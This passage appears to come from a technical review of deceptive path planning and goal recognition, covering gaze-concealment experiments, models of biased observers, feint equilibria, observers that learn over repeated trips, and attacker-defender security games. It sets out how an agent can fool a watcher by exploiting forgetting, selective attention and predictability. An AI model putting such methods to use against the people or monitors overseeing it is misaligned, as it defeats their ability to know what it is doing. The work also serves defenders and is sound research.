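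Hausfeld, von Hesler and Goldlücke (2020), in *Strategic gaze*, ran a cleaner test, with money at stake for both sides. A hider chose one of four boxes on a screen, and a seeker won by choosing the same box. In equilibrium both choose at random, and the seeker succeeds a quarter of the time. Seekers who saw recordings of hiders whose gaze had been private did better than seekers who saw no gaze. This advantage disappeared when hiders knew that the seeker was watching their gaze live. Most hiders then masked their choice with an uninformative pattern of looking, and some tried to mislead the seeker. By contrast, live gaze became more informative in games where both players gained by choosing the same box.

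People can also hide what they know without any training. In *Looking to Deceive* (2026), Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues had 25 students steal an envelope from a professor's office in a staged theft and try to conceal their involvement. Another 25 learned the details of the theft from an article and had no reason to hide them, and 25 more knew only that a theft had occurred. All 75 then looked at sets of four pictures, half of which included an object from the crime. Classifiers using only eye movements could distinguish the students who had read the article from the uninformed ones with high accuracy, but did no better than chance at distinguishing the thieves from the uninformed students.

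Gaze is harder to control when the task requires people to use their eyes. In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements*, people who were trying to hide which of four faces they knew looked longer at the familiar one. The difference vanished when the researchers told them to look equally at all four. But in a similar experiment by Lancry-Dayan, Nahari, Ben-Shakhar and Pertzov, participants also had to memorise the faces, and they looked more at the unfamiliar ones. They couldn't completely stop doing this even when they tried. The two games that Le and colleagues studied fit this pattern. Gaze probably remains informative to the extent that controlling it would make the deceiver worse at the task.

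A deceiver can also learn how the honesty degree works. Le and colleagues' participants knew that their gaze would count, but not that the model would give less weight to long stares. A player who knew this could make the model pick the decoy by staring at the real goal and only glancing at the decoy.

### An observer with human weaknesses

A deceiver can exploit a human observer's errors as well as their lack of information. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) adapt the recognition formula to predict what a person will believe, whether or not it is true. They start with the simplified formula for navigation, in which a goal's probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by e^(−β · Δ), and modify it to represent four features of human reasoning.

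**Carrying beliefs forward.** The original formula uses the same prior each time it evaluates the agent's path. Masters and colleagues instead use the probabilities from one step as the prior for the next. In the earlier example, where the agent goes via the left to reach the right-hand corner of a small grid, a fixed prior with β = 1 gives the right-hand goal a probability above 0.99 when the agent arrives. If the observer updates the prior after every move, that probability is about six in a million, so the observer is almost certain that the agent is going to the other goal when it is already at its real one.

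The modified formula counts the same evidence repeatedly, although Masters and colleagues present it as a more careful use of prior probabilities. The cost difference Δ already covers the whole path, so the first move to the left enters the calculation again at each of the 11 steps. An observer who used only the change in Δ since the previous step would get the same answer as with a fixed prior. The formula is therefore better understood as a model of a human mistake. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may be wrong, and cite an experiment by Vered, Kaminka and Biham in which people committed to a goal too soon and then held on to it too long.

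**Confirmation bias.** The observer also gives more weight to evidence that fits its current belief. Masters and colleagues set the rate parameter to

β = e^(−w)

where w is the extra distance that the latest move adds to the journey to the goal that was previously the most probable. A move along a shortest path to that goal has w = 0, so β is 1. On the small grid, a move directly away from it has w = 2, so β is 0.14 and the observer largely ignores the contrary evidence. With this change, the right-hand goal's probability on arrival drops to about one in a billion.

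In the paper's example, an agent zigzags between two goals and ends up at a third. When it arrives, the observer is 96% sure that it is heading for the goal it first approached. An agent can deceive a naive observer who uses the original formula only until it comes within a certain distance of its real goal, but these modifications remove that limit.

**Selective attention.** When several things happen at once, the observer notices and remembers only one. Masters and colleagues score each event by multiplying its intensity, relative to everything else happening at that moment, by its relevance. Relevance is the rationality measure of the path the observer would remember after adding this event. An event that fits an efficient journey therefore displaces one that doesn't.

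This gives a deceiver two ways to hide. It can spend resources on a more intense distraction, or stage one that looks more sensible. In one example, an agent takes a roundabout path to its real goal while staging simultaneous events along a direct path to a decoy. At three successive steps, the decoy events have a relevance of 1 and the real ones have 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58. If all the events are equally intense, the observer remembers only the decoy path and becomes 99% sure that the decoy is the real goal. It does not remember the odd behaviour that would have warned a recogniser that uses the rationality measure.

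**Memory decay.** The intensity of each memory shrinks by a constant factor at every step, and the observer forgets an event when its intensity falls below a threshold. If the factor is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1, the observer remembers an event of intensity 1 for 10 steps and an event of intensity 10 for 20. Once the observer has forgotten where the agent started, it measures all costs from the first place it remembers. It may then conclude that a different goal best explains the rest of the path. A deceiver could exploit this by waiting between the revealing part of its journey and the part it wants the observer to interpret.

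Masters and colleagues demonstrated these effects with worked examples on grids but did not test the combined model on people. Their formulas are only one way to represent the established psychology they draw on, and a deceiver would still have to find out how quickly a particular observer forgets.

Expecting deception may not protect an observer with these weaknesses. Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) point out in *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* that magicians reliably fool audiences who know they are about to be deceived. A magician may carry out the secret step before the trick seems to begin or after it seems to end, when the audience is paying less attention. Even a spectator who suspects everything can't reconsider evidence they never noticed or have forgotten.

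### When do people become suspicious?

*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, the study in which 30 people watched animated agents, provides some direct evidence about human observers. Masters and colleagues presented it in 2026 as a workshop paper at a conference on automated planning. Its deceptive agents followed what the researchers call a shoe-tying plan, after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while tailing a suspect. Under this plan, the agent makes the halfway advances and random detours described above until it is close enough to the real goal that a naive observer would have to consider that goal the most probable.

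The agent doesn't need to calculate the observer's beliefs along the way, but the method is inefficient. The published procedure checks the distance to the real goal only at the end of a detour, so the plan ends only when a randomly chosen place is close enough to that goal. Progress towards the goal before each detour doesn't accumulate.

Masters and colleagues recruited participants online and showed each of them 15 videos, covering five behaviours in each of the three settings. The behaviours were loitering, shoe-tying, keeping a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable, going directly to a safe goal, and going directly to a dangerous one. Participants could also press a button to declare an agent safe. The researchers obtained 430 valid trials.

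| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before flagging | Average distance from nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to safe goal | 23% | 13% | 14 | 13.8 |
| Direct to dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22 | 14.6 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 74% | 24 | 11.3 |
| Shoe-tying | 88% | 79% | 30 | 11.6 |

The disguises delayed suspicion more than they prevented it. Participants flagged shoe-tying agents almost as often as agents that went straight to a dangerous goal, but only after nearly twice as many steps. Ambiguous and shoe-tying agents also got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before participants flagged them, which might be enough for a deceiver who needs only a little more time.

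The study gives less information about how well people distinguish deception from innocent behaviour. Twelve of each participant's 15 videos showed an agent with a dangerous goal, so someone who flagged every agent would have been right 80% of the time. No video showed an innocent agent wandering or making detours, so it is unclear whether people reacted to the strange paths or mainly to the approach to a dangerous goal. Participants flagged the agent in 23% of the trials where it went directly to a safe goal, and were most likely to do so in the delivery network, where the agents' actions were hardest to follow.

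## Why does deception designed for a naive observer fail against one who expects it?

An observer who knows how an agent deceives can often work out its real goal from the deceptive behaviour itself. Suspecting deception, without knowing how the agent deceives, is not enough to identify the goal.

1. A fixed deceptive rule links behaviour to the real goal. It takes the real goal as input and returns a path, and different goals usually give different paths.
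2. An observer who knows the rule, or has learned it from earlier encounters, can invert it. The observer works out the path that the rule would give for each candidate goal, and keeps the goals whose paths match what it sees.
3. Behaviour therefore hides the real goal only if it is about equally likely under several goals.

On the small grid, an agent that always exaggerates first moves away from its real goal. An observer who knows this rule can identify the goal after one move, just as it could with an agent that never tried to deceive.

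Bayes' rule gives a more exact version of the third step. Write B for the observed behaviour, and R and L for the right and left goals:

P(R | B) / P(L | B) = [P(B | R) / P(B | L)] · [P(R) / P(L)]

The behaviour leaves the observer's belief unchanged only if P(B | R) equals P(B | L). If the agent always exaggerates, it moves left with probability 1 under R and 0 under L, so a move to the left makes the observer certain of R. Between these extremes, the behaviour reveals some information about the goal. If it is twice as likely under R as under L, an observer who began at 50–50 moves to about 67–33 in favour of R.

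A fixed rule can still hide an agent's goal from an observer who knows the rule. If agents bound for either corner go straight up the middle of the grid, knowing the rule doesn't help the observer tell which corner an agent is heading for until it turns. Ambiguity can therefore work even against an observer who expects it. Exaggeration works better than ambiguity on a naive observer but fails against one who expects it.

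A deceiver facing an observer who expects deception needs behaviour that is equally likely for each candidate goal under the rule the deceiver really follows. Behaviour that only makes a naive formula rate the goals as equally probable isn't enough. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a planner that hides a robot's goal among several candidates, and explains that the method is not secure because an adversary with the same planner can run it once with each candidate as the real goal. If only one of these runs reproduces what the robot did, the adversary has found the goal.

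In the secure version, the robot picks one of k candidate goals at random and gives it to the planner as the "true" goal. It then follows the resulting plan, which must also be compatible with the real goal. The adversary can rerun the planner to discover which goal the robot drew, but the draw doesn't depend on the real goal. The adversary therefore identifies the real goal with probability at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent. The real goal can stay hidden to the end only if the adversary's view is incomplete, because an adversary who sees where the robot stops can tell which goal it reached.

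### What a feint is worth

A small game shows how much an agent loses when the observer stops being naive. The agent has two equally likely goals. The observer sees which goal the agent first heads for and then guesses the real one. The agent loses 1 point if the guess is correct. It also loses 0.2 points, for the extra time or fuel, whenever it feints by first moving towards the wrong goal. The table gives the agent's total loss.

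| | Agent goes directly | Agent feints |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer trusts the heading** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Observer inverts the heading** | 0 | 1.2 |

An agent that always feints loses 0.2 against a naive observer. It loses 1.2 against an observer who always inverts the agent's heading to guess its goal, which is more than it would lose by making its goal obvious.

In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The agent feints half the time, because at any other frequency the observer could gain by always trusting the agent's heading or always betting against it.

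Now suppose the observer trusts the heading with probability q, and write c for the cost of a feint. Going directly costs the agent q on average, and feinting costs c + (1 − q). The two are equal when

q = (1 + c) / 2

With c = 0.2, the observer trusts the heading 60% of the time and the agent's expected loss is 0.6. Of this, 0.5 comes from the observer guessing correctly half the time and 0.1 from the agent feinting on half the trips.

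The observer trusts the heading more often than not, even though half of all headings are feints. If it trusted only half the time, the agent would lose 0.5 on average by going directly and 0.7 by feinting. The agent would then stop feinting, and the observer would do better by trusting every heading. The larger the penalty for feinting, the more often the observer has to trust the heading to keep the agent feinting. With no penalty, the observer trusts half the time, as in Dragan and colleagues' robot game. Once the penalty equals the agent's loss from a correct guess, feinting gains the agent nothing.

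The agent's equilibrium cost of 0.6 is three times its cost against a naive observer, but still well below the cost of 1 for a known goal. Deception therefore still helps against an observer who expects it, but only if it is unpredictable. The next table shows the agent's cost if it feints at some other frequency and the observer learns that frequency.

| How often the agent feints | Cost against a naive observer | Cost against an observer who knows the frequency |
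|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of trips | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Always | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The columns agree for feint rates up to 50%, because an observer who knows that most headings point to the real goal will trust them, as a naive observer does. Above 50%, feinting more often helps the agent against the naive observer but hurts it against the informed one. An agent that feints on more than five trips in six does worse against the informed observer than an agent that never hides its goal.

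A route that serves both goals equally well can be cheaper than mixing. If such a route costs a extra and the observer has to guess before the agent turns off it, the agent pays 0.5 + a, which is less than 0.6 if a is below 0.1. On the small grid, the route up the middle costs nothing extra. (A later section compares equilibrium play with deceptive paths that ignore the observer's response.)

Having more decoys to choose from also helps the agent. With five equally likely goals, an agent that always feints can pick one of the four wrong goals at random. An observer who knows this can rule out only the goal the agent seems to be heading for, and so guesses correctly 25% of the time, compared with 20% without watching. If each real goal had its own fixed decoy, an observer who knew the pairings would be right every time.

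### Why correct updating can't mislead on average

An observer who knows how often the agent feints will still be wrong on some trips. Suppose the agent feints 80% of the time. When it heads left, the observer gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.8. On trips to the right-hand goal, the observer therefore gives that goal a probability of 0.8 when the agent feints and 0.2 when it doesn't. The average is 0.68, up from 0.50 before the observer saw anything, so watching the agent helps on average even though it misleads the observer on one trip in five. If the agent feints half the time, the average stays at 0.50 and watching doesn't help.

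The average probability the observer gives the true state can never fall below the observer's starting belief in it. *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) proves a stronger version of this result. Alice doesn't know the true state and applies Bayes' rule to the signals she receives. Carroll knows the true state and predicts what Alice will come to believe. Carroll always expects Alice to give the true state a high probability more often than Alice expects to.

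Signals that point to a goal are more common when that goal is real. If p is the prior probability of goal G and Q is its probability after a signal, then that signal is Q/p times as frequent when G is real as it is overall. The average of Q when G is real is therefore the overall average of Q², divided by p. The overall average of Q is p, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the overall average of Q² is at least p². Dividing by p shows that the average of Q when G is real is at least p.

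*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) adds that the average probability the observer gives the true goal rises or stays the same with each further observation. Against an observer who updates correctly, a deceiver can therefore at best keep that average at the prior. A deceiver does much better against a naive observer only because that observer has the wrong probabilities for the deceiver's behaviour.

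### Repeated exposure in people

People who don't know a deceiver's rule at first can learn it. In the last of their studies, Dragan and colleagues had 51 people watch a simple robot on a screen move towards one of two goals in each of six rounds. Participants guessed the goal halfway through each movement, then watched the rest and saw whether they were right. One group saw a robot that exaggerated its movement towards the decoy every time, and another saw one that kept its motion ambiguous. A third group's robot exaggerated towards the decoy in the first round, and after that was equally likely to do so again or to convey its real goal clearly.

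In the first round, exaggeration deceived everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous motion deceived about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous motion deceived significantly more people. But over all six rounds, the two strategies didn't differ significantly. The groups were small, and exaggeration's early successes made up for some of its later failures.

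The mixed strategy caused significantly more wrong guesses overall than either of the others. Its robot conveyed the decoy in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, and participants tended to keep believing it, so they did worse in those rounds than in the two honest ones. Someone who always trusted the robot would have been wrong in four of the six rounds. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only that the observer is wrong half the time, so it succeeded here partly because the robot deceived in most rounds and participants were slow to stop trusting it. Dragan and colleagues expected trust to fall to about 50% over a longer series, at which point mixing would work no better than ambiguity.

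### An observer that learns from every trip

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, replaced the human observer with a neural network and ran the contest for 400 trips. The agent crosses a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares, with obstacles and five candidate goals. On each trip, the observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the path and gives each goal a probability. Afterwards, the observer receives the whole path and the real goal, and the agent receives the observer's probabilities. Both can then adjust before the next trip.

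The observer is an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its only input is the agent's coordinates. Cao and colleagues first trained it on shortest paths, so it begins as a roughly naive observer. After each trip, it takes one small training step that raises the probability it assigns to the real goal given that path. It learns the link between routes and goals from these examples, without any description of how the agent deceives.

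Cao and colleagues tested two existing deceptive planners that choose ambiguous paths on the assumption that the observer never changes. One, called AM, did well at first because the observer had seen only efficient paths. But AM takes much the same route every time. The probability that the observer assigned to the real goal rose steadily over the 400 trips, and by the last trip the observer was identifying the goal early in the path. The other planner's performance also declined, though Cao and colleagues plot the decline without stating its size.

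They also tried a reactive agent that uses the observer's latest probabilities to adjust its behaviour after each trip. Its performance also declined, because it adapts to the observer it has just faced, and by the next trip that observer has learned something new.

Their own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adjusts the agent at two levels. The lower level works like the reactive agent. After each trip it changes the agent's policy slightly, so as to increase a reward with three parts:

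- a reward for reaching the real goal by a short path;
- a bonus proportional to 1 − P(real goal), where P is the observer's probability;
- a penalty that grows as the observer's probabilities move away from an even spread over the five goals.

After every second trip, the upper level changes the lower level's starting policy, θ₀, to reduce the loss at θ₂, the policy reached after two further adjustments. The aim is for θ₂ to work against the observer as it will be by then.

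Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, this method kept the real goal's probability lower than any other method did on both map sizes, though its paths were slightly longer. It also kept the observer uncertain for more of the journey, as measured from the last deceptive point, Masters and Sardina's term for the place on a path after which no step is deceptive. When the upper level acted after every trip instead of every second one, the method performed about as well as the reactive agent. Waiting too long between upper-level changes also weakened the method slightly.

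In another test, pirates chased the agent by taking the shortest path to whichever goal the observer considered most probable. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience. The agent with two levels, which used the new method, was caught least often, and its capture rate rose most slowly.

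### What the learning experiment leaves open

Cao and colleagues say the method succeeds because it anticipates the observer's learning. Their proof relies on a term for how the agent's path will change the observer's next training step. However, their formula for the upper-level change doesn't contain this term, and they also ignore second-order derivatives to save computation. As a result, the formula only moves the starting policy in the direction that would have helped against the most recent observer.

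Another possible explanation is that the two-level agent's routes vary more. In the paper's plots, they keep spreading into new areas, while the reactive agent's routes stay in a tight cluster. An observer that learns from past routes has an outdated model of the agent's rule whenever the routes change. The two-level agent may therefore benefit from being hard to predict, even if it predicts nothing about the observer.

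It is also unclear how much of the observer's improvement comes from inverting a rule. The full version of the paper states in one place that the real goal is drawn anew for each trip, but in another it describes drawing a start and goal once, at the beginning of the experiment. If the real goal stayed the same for 400 trips, an observer that is told the answer each time could learn which goal is always right and beat a deceiver with a fixed route without learning anything about deception.

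As feedback, the observer always learns the real goal, which is plausible if it can see where vehicles end up. The agent always sees the observer's probabilities, which is harder to imagine outside a laboratory. The crew of a cash truck might infer from an ambush that someone guessed their route, but they wouldn't learn what probability the robbers had given each alternative. Both adaptive agents depend on these probabilities, although Cao and colleagues don't let the agent see them during a trip, so it can only correct its behaviour afterwards.

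However, the observer is weaker than a fully strategic one because it makes only one small adjustment per trip, uses only the latest path, and doesn't consider that the agent may be changing its behaviour in response. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed deceptive route becomes less effective over repeated trips, but it doesn't test the two-level method against an observer that expects the routes to change.

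### When the observer can't invert the rule

In a single encounter, the observer has no past behaviour by this agent to learn from. It may still know the rule from another source, such as a copy of the planner or encounters with other agents of the same kind. If it knows only how common feints are in general, it may be right to trust the heading even though some agents will fool it. Suppose 10% of agents feint and the rest go directly. Trusting the heading then gives the right answer 90% of the time, and each feinting agent escapes but loses 0.2 by feinting. The deceivers don't need to randomise, because enough other agents go directly for the observer to keep trusting the heading.

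People may also fail to notice that the deceiver is following a rule. Dragan and colleagues had 12 participants play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot arm was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot reached deceptively. Five of the 12 thought the deception was unintentional, and three of these believed the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. An observer who explains the movement this way has little reason to expect the same trick next time.

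An observer who misjudges how often an agent feints can do worse than one who doesn't watch at all. Suppose the observer believes that the agent feints on 80% of trips, when the true figure is 20%. On the 20% of trips with a feint, the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.8. On the other 80%, it gives the real goal a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.32, well below the 0.50 it started with. The guarantee against being misled on average no longer holds, because it assumes that the observer has the right probabilities. A deceiver known for feinting can exploit this by going straight to its goal. If the observer takes the heading for a feint, the deceiver misleads it without taking a detour. A later section discusses how far each side should pursue this kind of reasoning.

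The observer's model can be wrong in several ways. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, list the agent's beliefs, goals, capabilities and rewards among the things an observer has to model. They also stress the observer's computing power, and note that almost all the work they survey assumes a perfectly rational observer. Inversion takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to work out what a deceiver would do for every candidate goal before the agent arrives. An observer who doubts its model can always ignore the agent's heading and guess. In the two-goal game, a coin toss is right half the time however often the agent feints.

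An observer that inverts too readily misreads honest agents. In the example where 10% of agents feint, an observer that inverted every heading would misread the other 90%. That policy would still give it a lower expected loss than trusting every heading if trusting a feint harmed it more than nine times as much as misreading an honest agent.

The agents most at risk of being misread include those that try hardest to be clear. A robot working alongside people may exaggerate its motion towards its real goal so that they can tell early what it is about to do. An observer who has learned to treat exaggeration as a feint will conclude that the robot has a different goal. In the bottle game, participants rated the robot significantly less trustworthy after one deceptive reach. Some commented that the robot had broken no rules, but that they trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

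## When should a defender stop watching and protect a target?

In the games so far, the observer only had to name the real goal. In a security setting, it also has to act on its guess, for example by moving troops from a base to the place under threat. Such an observer is called a defender, and the agent it watches is called an attacker. Moving resources takes time, so a defender that watches longer makes a better guess but may be too late to use it. Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues pointed out in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (2014) that many applications need recognition to be timely as well as precise.

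The first games between attackers and recognisers had no such deadline. They modelled an attacker that chooses its actions to avoid recognition.

### Recognition as a game

Sviatoslav Braynov proposed one of these games in 2006. An attacker moves through an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take from an entry point to one of several targets. At each move the defender can remove one edge, which makes one step impossible, and both sides choose at the same time. According to *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, 2012), Braynov argued that rational players would play an equilibrium of this game. But he left the recognition to whatever existing algorithm the defender chose, and reported no experiments.

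Lisý and colleagues made recognition part of the game. At each step, the attacker chooses an action and the defender chooses a sensor setting. Neither sees the other's choice, but the defender gets a sensor reading, which may indicate the wrong action. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the value of its completed plan divided by 1 plus the number of actions the defender identified correctly. A plan worth 86 earns the attacker 86 if the defender identifies none of its actions, 43 if it identifies one and about 29 if it identifies two.

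The defender can rule out any plan that a rational attacker would not choose. Suppose plans A, B and C have expected payoffs of 9, 9 and 7 for the attacker, and the observations alone give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A recogniser that ignores payoffs picks C. So does one that multiplies each probability by the payoff, because the products are 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. Lisý and colleagues rule out C because A and B have higher payoffs, then pick B as the more probable of the two. If the attacker values the plans differently from what the defender assumes, the defender will still rule out C, however strongly the observations favour it.

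Solving the game exactly is impractical. With five options for each player and ten moves, the full tree of possible games has more than 10²⁰ nodes. Lisý and colleagues instead use a form of Monte Carlo tree search. They build a separate tree for each player, containing only what that player can know, and explore both trees by simulating many games. In each simulation, the program picks a plan for the attacker and a series of sensor settings for the defender, draws the sensor readings at random and calculates the payoff. It then updates the scores of those choices, so that later simulations favour choices that have done well. They expected this method to approach an equilibrium but had no complete proof.

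They tested it on a simplified computer network. The attacker has 12 possible actions, such as scanning for a service or emailing malware to users, and these combine into more than 150,000 plans. The defender is an intrusion detection system with three settings, each suited to actions that produce a certain volume of traffic. They ran their own algorithm for ten minutes and took five plans that it chose often. The most common accounted for 30% of the simulations and the fifth for just over 1%. They then ran the recogniser 200 times against each plan.

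Across the five plans combined, the defender kept the attacker's payoff significantly lower than if it had chosen settings at random or always used the same one. It did only slightly worse than a defender who knew the plan in advance and picked the best setting for each action. The recogniser ranked the real plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the real plan's median rank was 5.

Lisý and colleagues call this promising, given the number of possible plans, but a rational attacker would rarely or never use most of them. Always guessing the most common plan, without any sensor data, would have been right in 20% of the runs. The attacker's plans also came from the same algorithm that the defender used to predict them. The defender did worst against the fifth plan, which the algorithm chose least often, so it would probably do even worse against an attacker who reasons differently.

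### A new guess at every step

In that game, the defender never protects anything. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017), made protection part of each move. Chance assigns the attacker one of several targets, with probabilities that both sides know, and only the attacker learns which. At every step the attacker moves to a neighbouring location on a map while the defender chooses one target to protect. The attacker doesn't see that choice. The payoffs to the defender, which are also the attacker's losses, have three parts:

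- an amount *d* for every step the attacker takes;
- a bonus *b* for every step on which the defender protects the right target;
- a loss *u* when the attacker reaches its target.

A longer route may make the attacker's target more ambiguous, but each extra step reduces the attacker's payoff by *d* and gives the defender another chance to protect the right target.

A full strategy for the defender would specify what to do after every possible history of the game, and the number of histories grows exponentially. Ang and colleagues restrict the defender to stationary strategies, which depend only on where the attacker is now. Write f(G, s) for the probability that the defender protects target G when the attacker is at location s. For an attacker bound for G, each step from s then has an expected cost of

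d + b · f(G, s)

The loss *u* occurs exactly once on any route, so it doesn't affect which route is best. The attacker only has to find the shortest path on a map where the defender's probabilities set the length of each road. Since a shortest path depends only on the map, the attacker gains nothing from a strategy that takes its past moves into account.

The defender has to set these lengths well for all targets at once, because a higher probability of protecting one target means a lower probability of protecting the others. Let V(G, s) be the total that the defender can still expect from an attacker who is at s and bound for G. The defender chooses the probabilities so as to maximise

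the sum over all targets G of P(G) · V(G, start)

subject to a constraint for each target, each location s and each neighbouring location j:

V(G, s) ≤ d + b · f(G, s) + V(G, j)

The right-hand side is lower by *u* if j is the target, and V is 0 once the attacker has arrived. Under these constraints, the defender can't count on more than it would get if the attacker made its best next move. The objective and the constraints contain only weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Its size grows only polynomially with the size of the map. The same calculation also gives the attacker's strategy, as the probability that an attacker with a given target uses each road. In a second version of the game, the defender can block some roads beforehand.

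### What a defender loses by forgetting the route

In games where both sides know the payoffs, there is always an optimal stationary strategy. Ang and colleagues left open whether this is also true when the defender doesn't know the target. They expected stationary strategies to be at least a good approximation, because much of the information about the attacker's intentions is already in its location. On a small road map, however, restricting play to stationary strategies can lower the defender's payoff.

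- From the start, one road leads to a left junction and another to a right junction.
- From the left junction, one road leads to the left target and another to a central crossroads. From the right junction, one road leads to the right target and another to the same crossroads.
- From the crossroads, one road leads to each target.

The targets are equally likely, a correct guess is worth 1 to the defender, and *d* and *u* are 0. The best stationary strategy is to guess each target with probability 1/2 at the start and at the crossroads, and to guess the nearer target with probability 3/4 at each junction. An attacker bound for the left target then loses 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 if it goes directly, and also loses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25 if it goes round by the right junction and the crossroads. The defender can't gain by always guessing the nearer target at the junctions, because the attacker would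 go round and lose only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1.

A defender who remembers the route can do better by always guessing the nearer target at a junction, then switching to the other target if the attacker turns off to the crossroads. The left-bound attacker now loses 1.5 whether it goes directly or goes round, so the defender gains 20% more than with the best stationary strategy. At the crossroads, a stationary defender has to treat attackers from the left and the right alike, although the junction they came through is the main evidence of where they are going.

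The linear program still guarantees the defender at least the calculated payoff against any attacker, though a higher guarantee is sometimes possible. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction in a game with the roles reversed, where the defender knows which asset is real and tries to mislead the attacker. The strategies depend on the whole history, and a linear program can still find them for any number of candidate assets. But the program covers the full tree of possible histories, so it grows quickly as the game gets longer.

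### One decision that can't be reversed

The defender in Ang and colleagues' game can switch targets at every step without penalty, so it never has to decide when to stop watching. Troops can't change position so easily. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) studies a defender that chooses a target once and can't switch afterwards.

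As before, the target is random and only the attacker learns it. The attacker then chooses a walk to that target from a list known to both sides. The defender sees every step and may choose which target to protect at any point, including before the attacker has moved. It earns 0 if it chooses the wrong target. Otherwise it succeeds with probability q(x), where x is the attacker's remaining distance to the target, and this probability falls as the attacker gets closer.

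Bernardini and colleagues describe the defender's strategy using prefixes, where a prefix is the part of a walk that the defender has seen so far. A *prefix cut* is a set of prefixes that contains exactly one from each possible walk, so the defender decides exactly once, whatever the attacker does. A complete strategy consists of a prefix cut and a target to protect for each prefix in it.

Their simplest example has two equally likely targets, and q(x) = x/4. Each target has a short walk and a long one.

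- The short walk has legs of length 1 and 2. The first leg ends at a place that lies on the way to only one target, so it reveals the goal.
- The long walk has legs of length 2, 1 and 1. The first leg ends at a place shared by the long walks to both targets. The second leg reveals the goal.

Suppose the defender decides at the origin by tossing a coin. It is right half the time, and when it is right, it succeeds with probability 3/4 if the attacker is on a short walk and 1 if the attacker is on a long one. Its average payoff is therefore 3/8 or 1/2, respectively.

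Now suppose the defender waits. If the attacker takes the short walk, the defender knows the target after one leg, with a distance of 2 remaining, and gets a payoff of 2/4 = 1/2. If the attacker takes the long walk, the defender can toss a coin at the shared place, for a payoff of 1/2 × 2/4 = 1/4. Or it can wait for the next leg and be certain of the target, but by then the remaining distance is 1, so the payoff is also 1/4.

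| | Attacker takes a short walk | Attacker takes a long walk |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender decides at the origin** | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| **Defender waits** | 1/2 | 1/4 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the defender decides at the origin, the attacker prefers short walks, which leave less time for protection. The defender should then wait, because short walks reveal the target early. But if the defender waits, the attacker prefers long walks, and then the defender should decide at the origin.

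If the defender decides at the origin with probability p, the attacker's two options are equally good when

(3/8)p + (1/2)(1 − p) = (1/2)p + (1/4)(1 − p)

This gives p = 2/3. By the same calculation, the attacker takes a short walk with probability 2/3. The defender then earns 5/12 (about 0.42) on average.

In two games out of three, the defender therefore commits to a target before it has seen anything. Watching still has some value. A defender who always decided at the origin would earn 3/8, or about 0.38, because the attacker would always take a short walk. One who always waited would earn only 1/4. Waiting would earn 1/2 against an attacker who ignored the defender and always took the shortest route.

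### Why the defender may decide at once

Bernardini and colleagues then change only the probability that protection succeeds. It is now 1 if the attacker is at least 3 away from the target, and x/3 at any smaller distance x. This is saturation, meaning that more time doesn't help beyond a certain distance. With this change, the defender always decides at the origin rather than spending some of the spare time watching, even though it is more effective than before at every distance between 0 and 4.

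Without saturation, a short walk left the defender less time even if it decided at once, so the attacker had a good reason to take short walks even though they gave away the target. With saturation, a defender who decides at the origin has enough time on either walk and earns 1/2 on both. The attacker therefore gains nothing from short walks and can take the long, ambiguous walk as often as it likes. Waiting earns the defender 2/3 against a short walk but only 1/3 against a long one, so waiting is no better than deciding at once if the attacker takes long walks at least half the time.

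More saturation reverses the result. The table extends the example to defenders who need even less notice, by varying the distance from which protection is certain. (The success probability always falls in a straight line from 1 at that distance to 0 at the target.)

| Protection is certain from a distance of | Deciding at the origin earns (short / long) | Waiting earns (short / long) | Best policy | Value of the game |
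|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/8 / 1/2 | 1/2 / 1/4 | Origin two thirds of the time | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1/2 / 1/2 | 2/3 / 1/3 | Always at the origin | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 / 1/2 | 1 / 1/2 | Wait | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 / 1/2 | 1 / 1 | Wait until certain | 1 |

When protection is certain from a distance of 2, waiting is never worse than deciding at the origin, and it is better if the attacker takes a short walk. When protection is certain from a distance of 1, the defender can wait for the attacker to reveal its target on either walk and still protect it every time. Deciding at the origin is therefore best only in the middle of the range, where the defender has more than enough time at the start but too little once the ambiguous part of the route is over.

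### Finding the best moment to stop

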